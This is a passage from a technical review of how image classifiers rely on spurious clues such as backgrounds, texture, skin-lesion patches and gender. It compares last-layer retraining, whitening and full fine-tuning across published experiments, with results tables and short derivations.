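| Mixed-Rand and original | 93.1% | 11.7% |

The last column seems to count every prediction that matched the background's class, including those where the random background came from the object's own class, as it does in about one in nine images. A perfect classifier would then score about 11% in this column, so the retrained layers rarely chose the background's class over the object's. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the column as cases where the prediction matched the background and not the object. That cannot be quite right, because the baseline classified about 86% of these images correctly, leaving only about 14% for errors of every kind.

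The accuracy gains may partly reflect the new layer adjusting to the rough edges of cut-out objects, which appear in the Mixed-Rand training images and all three altered test sets. Testing on Mixed-Same would have helped separate this effect from reduced reliance on backgrounds, but Kirichenko and colleagues did not include it.

### Why accuracy on original images fell

Retraining slightly lowered accuracy on the original images, where the background helps to identify the object. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from the object's class about one time in nine, which is chance level, so giving weight to the background does not improve the fit.

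Adding the original images limited the loss. In an equal mixture, the background comes from the right class in every original image and in one-ninth of the altered ones, or about 56% of the total. Background features therefore keep some of their weight. Training on unpasted photographs may also help, independently of the background.

Xiao and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they trained whole networks. A network trained on Mixed-Rand was 17.3 points more accurate on Mixed-Rand than one trained on original images, but less accurate on the originals. As on Waterbirds, giving up an informative clue reduced accuracy on images where the clue was still reliable, so this loss occurs when training whole networks as well as when retraining the last layer.

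Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the last-layer experiment with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. The model's accuracy rose greatly on unusual backgrounds, fell slightly on the original images and did not improve on ImageNet-R.

### Shape bias and stylised images

Texture is harder to remove than a background because it covers the object itself. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested its influence with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They counted only the answers that matched one of the two:

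shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for a standard ResNet-50. The measure excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so a high value does not imply high accuracy. A model that gave 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 other answers would have a shape bias of 80%.

To encourage networks to classify by shape, Geirhos and colleagues made Stylised ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This largely preserves the object's outline, but its texture no longer indicates the class. To check this, they trained networks that used only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. The right class was among the top five predictions for 70.0% of images when a network was trained and tested on ordinary images, but for only 10.0% when it was trained and tested on stylised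 ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the stylised images, alone or mixed with the originals. They compared the resulting models with networks from Geirhos and colleagues. ImageNet-C, in the last column, contains photographs with blur, noise and other corruptions. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give accuracy.

| What was trained, and on which images | Shape bias | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
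|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, ordinary images | 21.4 | 76.0 | 23.8 | 39.8 |
| Last layer, stylised images | 34.0 | 65.1 | 24.6 | 36.7 |
| Last layer, mixture | 30.6 | 74.5 | 27.2 | 40.7 |
| Whole network, stylised images | 81.4 | 60.3 | 26.9 | 38.1 |
| Whole network, mixture | 34.7 | 74.6 | 27.6 | 45.7 |
| Whole network, mixture, then fine-tuned on ordinary images | 20.5 | 76.8 | 25.6 | 42.3 |

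Retraining the last layer on stylised images alone raised shape bias by 12.6 points but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 10.9 points. Retraining on a mixture of stylised and ordinary images raised shape bias by 9.2 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.5. As with backgrounds, the last layer could still reduce its training loss on the ordinary images by using texture, which also helps on ordinary test images.

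Shape bias can increase without a loss of accuracy. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of ViT-B/16 on the mixture, shape bias rose from 36% to 39.9%, ImageNet accuracy from 79.2% to 79.7%, and ImageNet-C accuracy from 49.7% to 52.0%.

### Comparison with whole networks

Geirhos and colleagues trained whole networks from scratch on stylised images or the mixture, rather than fine-tuning the ImageNet classifier that supplied the features for last-layer retraining. The table therefore does not directly compare full fine-tuning with last-layer retraining, but it does show what a ResNet-50 can learn when its feature extractor is also trained.

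When trained on stylised images alone, the whole network reached a shape bias of 81.4%, while retraining only the last layer gave 34.0%. Texture carried no information about the class in either training set, but the last layer could only reweight features that the extractor had learned from ordinary photographs. Those features also explain why last-layer retraining gave higher accuracy on ordinary ImageNet than training the whole network only on stylised images.

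On the mixture, retraining only the last layer came much closer to retraining the whole network. Its ImageNet accuracy was within 0.1 points, and it achieved most of the gains in shape bias and on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-C, however, it gained only 0.9 points, compared with 5.9 for the whole network, so resistance to corruption seems to depend more on learning new features.

The network in the last row is evidence against a simple link between shape bias and good features. Geirhos and colleagues trained it on the mixture and then fine-tuned it on ordinary ImageNet. Its final shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below the original network's, but it was more accurate on all three image sets. It was also a better starting point for object detection, scoring 75.1 on a standard benchmark against the original's 70.7.

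Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that shape bias depends largely on the last layer, which can give more weight to texture even when the extractor represents shape well. This is plausible, but the fine-tuning may have changed the extractor too. Refitting only the last layer of the mixture-trained network on ordinary images would test this more directly.

The training loss may matter as well as the images. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) reports that CLIP also lost shape bias after fine-tuning on ImageNet, but kept it when the fine-tuning used CLIP's own loss, which trains the model to match images to captions.

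### Doubts about the shape-bias test

Recent work has questioned both the test and the original conclusion. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the conclusion. One problem with the test is that the texture in its images covers the background as well as the object. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' scores about as much as training on stylised images raised scores on the standard test. A network can therefore score higher without representing shape any better.

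The test can also miss a preference for shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) examined models whose training was meant to encourage the use of shape. The standard test found no significant shape preference (p = 0.181), but a revised benchmark found one (p = 0.018).

Because the feature extractor is frozen, the increases of 9 to 13 points can only come from a change in how the classifier uses existing features. The accuracy figures are a better measure of whether that change is useful.

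### When one feature contains both clues

As the small bird example showed, reweighting works poorly when one feature mixes both clues. Chew and Wang (2026) measured this mixing in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, using images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object. The object determined the label, and the digit was spurious. They swapped each part in turn for the corresponding part of another image and measured how much the network's output changed. The object's share of the total change indicates how much the network relies on it.

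| Network | Object's share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.9% |
| Last layer retrained | 81.6% |
| Last layer and final convolutional layer retrained | 85.7% |
| Last layer and new pooling step trained | 95.2% |
| Standard training without the spurious correlation | 95.6% |

Pooling explains much of the difference. Before pooling, a convolutional network has a grid of values for each feature, and some positions respond to the object while others respond to the digit. Standard pooling averages each grid into one number, so the last layer cannot separate the object from the digit. Chew and Wang replaced the average with an attention module that learns which positions to emphasise, and trained it together with the last layer on balanced images.

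The gain in accuracy was smaller than the change in reliance. The new pooling step raised minority-group accuracy from the 75.6% achieved by last-layer retraining to 79.0% on the digit-and-object images, and from 73.3% to 74.6% on Waterbirds. On coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the two methods performed about the same. Texture overlaps with shape similarly, so the pooling step would probably help more with backgrounds than with texture.

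### Newer backbones

Models trained with newer pretraining methods still rely on backgrounds. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) compared three vision transformers trained on about 92 million image–caption pairs. They froze each transformer and fitted a last layer to the original ImageNet-9 images. Accuracy was 96–97% on the originals, 89–91% on Mixed-Same and 77–80% on Mixed-Rand.

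Kirichenko and colleagues' older ResNet-50 reached 86% on Mixed-Rand with a last layer retrained on the same kind of images. Its extractor had an advantage because it was trained on ImageNet's own photographs and labels. Kuhn and colleagues did not retrain the last layer on altered images, so their results show that the problem persists but not how well retraining would work on newer extractors.

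*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found a similar weakness in DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels. The gap between its Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand accuracy was larger than for standard networks trained only on ImageNet. The paper also compared a frozen DINOv2 extractor with a fine-tuned one on bird species. Fine-tuning improved accuracy by 2% on ordinary bird photographs, but the fine-tuned model did worse than the frozen one when the backgrounds changed. The fine-tuning photographs had natural backgrounds, so training on them did not discourage the model from relying on the background.

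## Skin lesions with coloured patches: when features mix the lesion and the patch

Chew and Wang built their digit-and-object images themselves, so they knew which two clues a network might mix. Medical image collections can contain such pairs of clues by accident. In the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), nearly half of the benign lesions appear beside a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant lesions do. A network trained on these images could learn that a patch means a benign lesion. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested whether last-layer retraining corrects this in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*

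### The four groups before and after retraining

Le and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 with standard training on 14,445 benign images, 46% of them with patches, and 1,914 malignant images, all without patches. Retraining and testing also required malignant lesions with patches, but none existed, so they pasted patches onto 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images. They then refit the last layer by deep feature reweighting on the validation set, which now contained 60 images from each of the four groups. The accuracies below are averages over five runs.

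| Group | Test images | Standard training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 1,658 | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 1,658 | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 479 | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 479 | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 4,274 | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one on which the standard model is least accurate, and they keep the same group after retraining. Accuracy on that group rose by 21 points, from 64.4% to 85.8%. But the retrained model was least accurate on a different group, benign lesions without patches, at 77.7%. Under the usual definition, which uses whichever group is lowest at each stage, worst-group accuracy therefore rose by 13 points.

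Even the usual definition hides the loss, because a minimum doesn't reflect changes in groups that stay above it. Accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 94.3% to 77.7%, but the minimum still rose. In the test set, the network raises about 275 more false alarms on these lesions and finds about 100 more of the cancers without patches. The overall average fell because 78% of the test images are benign. If all four groups counted equally, the average would have risen from 80.9% to 89.5%. Which average matters more depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with an unnecessary biopsy.

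Much of the change may have little to do with patches. Malignant lesions made up 12% of the training images but half of the refitting images, which by itself pushes the last layer towards predicting "malignant". On images without patches, the mean of the benign and malignant accuracies rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. A developer might have got a similar result, with fewer missed cancers but more false alarms, by lowering the score needed for a "malignant" prediction, without retraining. Comparing AUCs would settle this, but Le and colleagues reported only accuracies.

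The standard model's results also suggest that the patch was not the main reason it missed cancers. Its accuracy on malignant images was about the same with a pasted patch (65.0%) as without one (64.4%), but should have been lower with the patch if the model had treated patches as strong evidence of a benign lesion.

After retraining, the network averaged 97% across the two classes on images with patches, but 82% on those without. One possible reason is that the new last layer told the classes apart by whether a patch was real or pasted. In both the refitting and test images, all the patches on benign lesions were real and all those on malignant lesions were pasted. Pasting patches onto some benign lesions too would have tested this.

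### Patch-only, lesion-only and mixed features

Le and colleagues then found that the new last layer gave a weight of exactly zero to 96% of the features on average, compared with 65% on Waterbirds. That left about 80 of the 2,048 features in use. They interpreted the zero-weight features as irrelevant, which is partly right. But the penalty on absolute weights also drops useful features when others carry the same information, and 240 images provided little evidence for keeping many.

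Le and colleagues found three kinds of feature. Some responded mainly to the patch, the surrounding skin or the edge of the image, and retraining had set their weights to zero. Others responded only to the lesion, even when a patch was present, and some of these had large weights after retraining. The third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one. Retraining kept some of these mixed features, so they concluded that the network's reasoning could still be flawed despite its higher worst-group accuracy. They gave examples of each kind but did not count the features of each kind, so the share of that accuracy that comes from mixed features is unknown.

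A last layer can sometimes use mixed features without relying on the patch. In the earlier example with a core feature c and a spurious feature s, retraining the last layer could not repair the single output c + 2s. Suppose instead that the extractor outputs two mixtures, u₁ = c + 2s and u₂ = c + s. Then 2u₂ − u₁ = c, so a last layer with weights of −1 and 2 removes the spurious part. A feature that stops responding to the lesion whenever a patch appears is harder to repair, because it then carries no information about the lesion.

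### What activation maps can show

The evidence for the three kinds of feature comes from activation maps. The map for feature j shows its value fⱼ(p) at each position p before pooling, and the map for the whole network adds up these values using the last layer's weights:

M(p) = Σ wⱼ fⱼ(p)

Le and colleagues compared such maps before and after retraining for three benign lesions with patches. In one, the high values moved from the patch to the lesion. In the other two, the lesion became more prominent but the patch still had some influence.

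Three images cannot show how common either outcome is. The maps are also less precise than they look. Each position in a late layer draws on a large part of the image, so a high value over the lesion may partly reflect a nearby patch. Le and colleagues warned that the maps might be inaccurate. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds that visual inspection assumes people can see the spurious feature, which they often cannot in medical scans.

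*ICON decomposition* (2026) checks explanation methods against a spurious feature of known strength by inserting an artificial microscope artefact into a chosen share of one class of ISIC images. A reliable method should give the artefact more importance as the network relies on it more. A more direct test for the coloured patches would be to add or remove the patch and measure the change in the score, much as Chew and Wang did with their digits.

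### When standard training leaves too little of the core feature

Le and colleagues suggested that the model might still rely on patches because logistic regression selects features poorly or because the extractor has not learned the core features well enough. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2022) found that whether the second problem arises depends on two kinds of noise. Core noise is the part of the label that the core feature cannot predict, for instance because some labels are wrong. Spurious noise is the extent to which the spurious feature fails to match the label.

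In the simplest version of their model, the label is y = c + ε_c. In training, the spurious feature is s = y + ε_s, and at test time it is only the noise ε_s. The noise terms have variances η_c² and η_s². The best predictor on the training data is

αc + (1 − α)s, where α = η_s² / (η_c² + η_s²)

Standard training therefore uses both features and gives more weight to the less noisy one. For example, α is 0.8 if the core noise has variance 1 and the spurious noise has variance 4, and 0.2 if the variances are swapped.

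This matters when the extractor outputs only the mixture. To recover the full core signal c, the last layer must multiply the mixture by 1/α, which also multiplies the spurious part s. The result is c + 0.25s when α = 0.8, and c + 4s when α = 0.2. Since s is pure noise at test time, the last layer in the second case can have only a weak core signal or a strong one with a lot of noise.

Ye and colleagues proved a more general version for a two-layer linear network with unlimited data. If the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise, the error after last-layer retraining approaches at most (1 + η_c²/η_s²) times the lowest possible error, which is 1.25 times in the first case above. If the core noise is larger, the error is at least 1 + kη_c²/(2η_s²) times the lowest possible error, where k is at most 1 and depends on the learned features. This lower bound can reach 3 times the lowest possible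 error in the second case.

They tested the prediction by changing some of the Waterbirds labels. The original dataset suits last-layer retraining well, with no core noise and 5% spurious noise. They fitted a new last layer to three extractors: one trained on Waterbirds in the standard way, one that used only the main directions of variation in the ImageNet features, and one trained with their own method, freeze-then-train. The figures are worst-group accuracies, in percent, on correctly labelled test images.

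| Core noise | Standard training | ImageNet features only | Freeze-then-train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| 4% | 92.8 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| 6% | 90.8 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| 10% | 87.6 | 93.1 | 92.4 |

Standard training on Waterbirds helped until the core noise exceeded the spurious noise of 5%, and then it did harm. These figures are not comparable with the earlier Waterbirds results because Ye and colleagues divided the images into two groups by background, instead of four by background and bird. On CelebA, with spurious noise set to 6%, training still helped slightly at 10% core noise, so in practice the point where training starts to do harm does not exactly match the spurious noise level.

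Freeze-then-train protects useful features from standard training. It keeps a quarter of the final features fixed, taken from the ImageNet network and chosen without using the labels. The other three-quarters come from a second copy of the network, which is trained as usual. The method then refits the last layer on all the features. On Waterbirds, it lost half a point with clean labels and gained nearly five with 10% label noise. However, the plain ImageNet features did slightly better at that noise level, so most of the benefit there came from avoiding damage to the features. On CelebA, the average gain over standard training was only 0.3 points.

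The theory plausibly explains mixed features in skin images, since a photograph of a lesion often leaves the diagnosis uncertain. But the patch is also a noisy clue, because a lesion without one may be benign or malignant. Without estimates of both kinds of noise, it is unclear whether the ISIC data meets the theory's condition.

### Whitening the features

If the extractor contains enough information but the linear fit uses it badly, changing the fit alone may work. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, identified one reason for a bad fit. Logistic regression often penalises squared weights, which favours directions in which the features vary widely, because a small weight on these directions can change the score.

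With the mixtures u₁ and u₂, a score equal to c needs weights of −1 and 2, for a penalty of 1 + 4 = 5, while a score equal to s needs weights of 1 and −1, for a penalty of 2. The fit therefore favours the spurious feature, even though the extractor's outputs contain both features in full.

Whitening removes this preference. It centres the features, replaces them with uncorrelated combinations and rescales each combination to a variance of 1. The penalty on any score then equals its variance, so c and s receive the same penalty. Standardising rescales each original feature separately and leaves their correlations in place.

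Holstege and colleagues fitted last layers to the original, biased training images, weighting the classes equally and using no group labels. On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over unprocessed features and by 23.6 points over standardised ones. It also gave a significant improvement on CelebA.

Whitening added less to deep feature reweighting, which already uses group-balanced images. It improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA. The number of images may explain why the results differed. In the version of Waterbirds used, the validation set contained only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced subset had 52 images, compared with 728 for CelebA. With so few images, the penalty has more influence on the fitted boundary.

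Whitening adds no information, so it cannot separate c from s if the extractor outputs only c + 2s. It helps only when the spurious feature lies in a high-variance direction, and it gave no significant gain on a text benchmark where that was apparently not the case. It can also magnify noise when there are about as many features as images, so Holstege and colleagues used an adjusted estimate of the variances. They did not test skin images, and they used a squared penalty throughout, so their results do not show how whitening would work with the absolute-value penalty that set 96% of the weights to zero.

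### Changing the features during training

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, train every layer so that the extractor produces better features in the first place. They average the features of each group and calculate two directions from the averages. The spurious direction, Δ_spur, is the difference between groups of the same class with different backgrounds. The core direction, Δ_core, is the difference between classes on the same background. With last-layer weights w and a typical spread σ in the scores, two quantities follow:

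S = w · Δ_spur / σ

C = w · Δ_core / σ

S measures how far the score moves when only the background changes, and C measures how far it moves when only the class changes. If each group's features follow a normal distribution with the same spread, and the spurious correlation is nearly perfect, the worst-group error is usually Φ((S − C)/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With C = 3 and S = 1, the error is 16%. Reducing S to 0 lowers it to 7%.

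Park and colleagues therefore train with the Group DRO loss plus a multiple of S and minus a multiple of C. Worst-group accuracy was 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA, compared with 78.6% and 89.0% for Group DRO alone. The Waterbirds gain is doubtful, since Kirichenko and colleagues got 91.4% on that dataset from Group DRO. The CelebA gain amounts to about four more photographs of blond men classified correctly.

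The results on coloured digits are stronger. When colour matched the label in 99% of the training images, the added terms raised worst-group accuracy from 38.7% to 56.0%. When one combination of colour and label was missing from the training data, they raised it from 44.1% to 59.6%. The ISIC images also lack one combination, because no malignant lesion has a patch. The benign images alone would be enough to estimate the patch direction, so the method could in principle apply to ISIC.

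Park and colleagues' method differs from last-layer retraining, however, because it starts from ImageNet weights and requires the full training set, with a group label for every image. A hospital with only a trained model and a few hundred labelled images could not use it in this form.

### Retraining with eight images per group

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several debiasing methods with very little data. For most tasks, they trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 800 images, with eight in each rare group. The tasks included judging the brightness of a small square against a misleading background, recognising smiles in photographs with a misleading watermark, and finding cancer in tissue images whose colour depended on the hospital (Camelyon17). The last task, Follicles, was to classify the growth stage of ovarian follicles,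 where size was the spurious feature. It had 1,205 training images, with at least 93 per group.

For last-layer retraining, Delzer and Bender reused eight training images from each group, or 93 for Follicles. They also updated all layers of the same biased networks with Group DRO, using the whole training set. A third method generated new images by altering existing ones until the network's prediction changed. A second network, trained on balanced data, then identified the images whose true class had not changed. Delzer and Bender added these to the training set and fine-tuned only the last layer. Each cell gives the average accuracy across the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

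| Task | Before | Last layer, reused images | All layers, Group DRO | Last layer, generated images added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, one rare group | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, one rare group | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
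| Blond hair, two rare groups | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond hair, one rare group | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, two rare groups | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, one rare group | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

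Last-layer retraining on reused images usually gave modest gains. Updating all layers with Group DRO gave higher worst-group accuracy on seven of the nine tasks. This is one of the few comparisons in which both methods start from the same biased network, but Group DRO was trained on 800 images and last-layer retraining on only 32, so the number of layers updated is not the only difference.

Reusing images seriously limited last-layer retraining. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely moved. On Follicles, it classified only 81.6% of them correctly, and last-layer retraining produced its largest gain in average accuracy. Unlike deep feature reweighting, Delzer and Bender's version also started from the old last layer and put no penalty on the weights. They acknowledged that held-out images would probably have worked better.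 Choosing when to stop training was also unreliable, because most validation sets had only two images in each rare group.

Delzer and Bender suggested that last-layer retraining may be insufficient for simple features such as brightness, which earlier layers may separate better. Their own results with generated images are evidence against this. On Squares with two rare groups, fine-tuning only the last layer on generated images reached 94.5% average accuracy, compared with 52.1% on the reused images. The frozen extractor must therefore have contained enough information about the square's brightness, and the shortage of suitable images was the larger problem. The generated images had an advantage, however, because a network trained on balanced data labelled them. On Camelyon17 with one rare group, they lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while eight real images per group raised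 it to 60.5%.

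## Face attributes: full fine-tuning adopts the correlations in its own data

In most of the comparisons so far, full fine-tuning and last-layer retraining used different images or started from different models. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, studied full fine-tuning by itself. They started from ResNet-50 networks with different biases, updated every layer on small sets of labelled images, and measured how much the starting bias still affected the fine-tuned models. Researchers call this carry-over bias transfer and have studied it mostly in language models, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026).

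### When the starting bias carries over

To get a strongly biased starting point, Wang and Russakovsky trained a network from random weights to tell men from women in CelebA. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 CelebA images for each of 11 attributes, including earrings, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

Bias here is the false-positive rate for women minus the rate for men, so a negative value means more false positives among men. The gap was larger with the gender network than with the most biased of the other three networks for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and eyebags, but not for seven other attributes.

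Two properties helped explain which attributes kept the bias. One was the correlation level, the share of women among people who have the attribute. With equal numbers of men and women, 50% means no correlation. The other was salience, or how easily a network learns gender compared with the attribute. Salience was measured by training a network on images in which gender and the attribute always went together, then testing which one it had learned better.

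In a regression on 22 cases, with each attribute at its natural correlation level and at 80%, bias carried over more when the correlation was stronger (coefficient 2.19, 95% interval 0.53 to 3.85) and when gender was easier to learn than the attribute (1.30, 0.27 to 2.34). Both intervals are wide, so the size of each effect is uncertain.

The number of images also mattered. The gender network ended up no more biased than a comparison network after fine-tuning on about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for eyebags, which are harder to see and more strongly correlated with gender. When Wang and Russakovsky used all of the roughly 130,000 training images, even a network that started from random weights reached the same accuracy and the same bias. Enough fine-tuning therefore replaced the starting model's bias with that of the new images rather than removing bias.

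More images did not always help. From COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, Wang and Russakovsky selected photographs in which the objects were strongly linked to gender. Increasing the number of these images from 1,000 to 10,000 widened the difference between a gender-trained network and a comparison network. They suggested that the network kept using gender because it was so useful for fitting these images.

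### Choosing a different correlation on purpose

If full fine-tuning adopts the correlations in its images, a developer can choose images with a weaker correlation. Wang and Russakovsky tested this by fine-tuning MoCo, a network pretrained without labels, to recognize eyebags. In the test set, women made up 20% of the people with eyebags. The researchers varied this share in the fine-tuning images from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points. Each fine-tuning set had 1,024 images, with equal numbers of men and women.

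They did this in two ways. One simulated collecting new images with the desired correlation. The other kept the original images and changed their weights in the loss. For example, counting each woman with eyebags 1.5 times and each man with eyebags 0.875 times raises women's weighted share of the people with eyebags from 20% to 30%.

| Women among people with eyebags, fine-tuning data | New images: AUC | New images: false-positive difference | Reweighted images: AUC | Reweighted images: false-positive difference |
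|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test set | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.892 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.886 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the difference by about two-fifths with no visible loss of AUC. At 40%, the difference almost disappeared, but AUC fell by 0.03. Some loss is expected because gender still helps predict eyebags in the test set. Reweighting reduced the difference less, probably because it adds no new women with eyebags for the network to learn from.

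Fine-tuning worked best on data deliberately made to differ from the test data. A developer who followed the usual advice and matched the two would have chosen 20%, the most biased of the three settings in the table. The right amount of correction also depends on the number of images. With only 128, Wang and Russakovsky needed larger changes to reduce the difference.

The gap in false-positive rates may have narrowed partly because the rate for women rose. The researchers set each model's cut-off so that its share of positive predictions matched the true share, which fixes the total number of positive predictions. Fewer positive predictions for men therefore mean more for women, and some of those will be false. The researchers reported only the difference between the two rates, so we can't tell how much each one changed. They also compared settings on test results, whereas a developer would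 need a separate validation set with gender labels to choose a good setting.

The same approach worked on COCO, though less consistently. In chair recognition, a network pretrained on scenes had an AUC of 0.84 and a false-positive difference of −0.024 when the fine-tuning data matched the test data at 20%. At 40%, the AUC was still 0.84 and the difference was −0.002.

Changing the fine-tuning data also helped when the starting model had never seen one variety of a class. Wang and Russakovsky built 12 classes out of pairs of attributes, such as light hair made up of blond and brown. They pretrained networks on only one variety, then fine-tuned them on 128 images, with half of the positive images from each variety. On the variety a network had not seen in pretraining, its AUC was 0.124 lower than that of a network pretrained on that variety. With 1,024 images, the deficit was 0.036. In a separate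 test, they raised the unfamiliar variety from 10% to 30% of the positive images. This closed the deficit for 6 of the 12 pairs with 128 images, and for 8 with 1,024.

### Do frozen layers explain why bias persists?

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, concluding that bias can persist even after training on unbiased images. Wang and Russakovsky thought this was probably because Salman and colleagues froze the network's layers. But Salman and colleagues also tested full fine-tuning, so their results can be used to check this explanation.

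In one experiment that supports the explanation, researchers added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a ResNet-18 on the altered dataset, and adapted the model to other classification tasks. They then counted how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image made the model misclassify it. When the new training images contained no squares, the bias carried over with both methods, though less with full fine-tuning. When the researchers added squares at random to new training images of every class, full fine-tuning removed the bias, but last-layer retraining left some of it.

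Their other experiments do not fit this pattern. In one, they trained a network to tell dogs from cats using photographs in which people appeared only with dogs. They then adapted it on 485 photographs of dogs and 485 of cats, none of which included people. A person in the picture still affected the network's answers, whether they had fine-tuned the whole network or retrained only the last layer.

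In another experiment, they adapted ordinary ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Pasting a tennis ball or a chain-link pattern onto the test images pushed the predictions towards particular classes. This again happened with both methods, but not with networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

The hardest case for the frozen-layer explanation comes from CelebA. Salman and colleagues trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 images in which 80% of the old faces were men and 80% of the young faces were women. They adapted it using 10,000 other images with as many old as young faces of each gender. They tried sets with no men, 20% men and 50% men. In every case, and with both methods, the result was more sensitive to gender than a network whose original training data had been balanced. (Their main text describes one of the plotted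 sets as half men, while the appendix describes it as 20% men, but the finding holds for both.)

Freezing therefore explains the result with random yellow squares but not the others. A shortage of images doesn't explain the CelebA result either, since 10,000 is more than twice the number that sufficed for eyebags. One difference between the studies is that Salman and colleagues' starting network had already learned to predict age, the same task, using gender as a clue, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's had learned only gender. Wang and Russakovsky also searched for the best learning rate, while Salman and colleagues used the same settings for full fine-tuning as for retraining the last layer.

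Frozen layers do not always pass on bias predictably either. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) froze ten CLIP networks and trained a small two-layer network to connect each one to a frozen language model. It compared each CLIP network's original bias with the combined system's bias in captioning images and answering questions about them. None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). This was a weak test, because with ten models a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. However, the connected networks represented images much more similarly than the originals did, with average similarity rising from 0.940 to 0.994. The connector had more capacity than a last layer and was trained on far more images than most debiasing projects have.

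### Clues that the new images do not contain

A simple calculation accounts for most of these findings. Take the earlier example of a last layer with a weight for the core feature c and another for the spurious feature s. For one image with label y (1 or 0) and predicted probability p, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

(y − p) · (c, s)

If s is zero in every new image, its weight never changes. For example, training on photographs without tennis balls, however many there are, doesn't teach the network to stop reacting to tennis balls.

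Random yellow squares appear in the new images but carry no information about the label, so their weight moves towards zero, as in the earlier example with balanced groups. With eyebags at a 20% correlation level, gender still helps predict the label and keeps some weight. An "unbiased" dataset may therefore either lack the spurious feature or contain it in a form that doesn't help predict the label, and only the second kind corrects a biased model.

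Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved a general version for logistic regression. Suppose the new images vary in only some directions of the feature space, and their loss has a minimum. With a suitable learning rate, gradient descent reaches

w_final = w_data + w_start⊥

Here w_data depends only on the new images, and w_start⊥ is the part of the starting weights in directions where those images do not vary. The starting weights therefore affect the final model only in those directions. This may also be why small datasets preserve more of the starting bias, since a few hundred images vary in fewer directions. The theorem assumes fixed features and training to convergence, so it is only a guide to full fine-tuning of a deep network. It does not explain why gender bias survived Salman and colleagues' half-male dataset.

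The theorem also predicts that pretraining, even on a vast collection of images, can offset bias in the fine-tuning set only for inputs unlike the images in that set. For example, if the fine-tuning set has mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs but some of every combination, the starting weights make no difference to how the model handles an outdoor cat.

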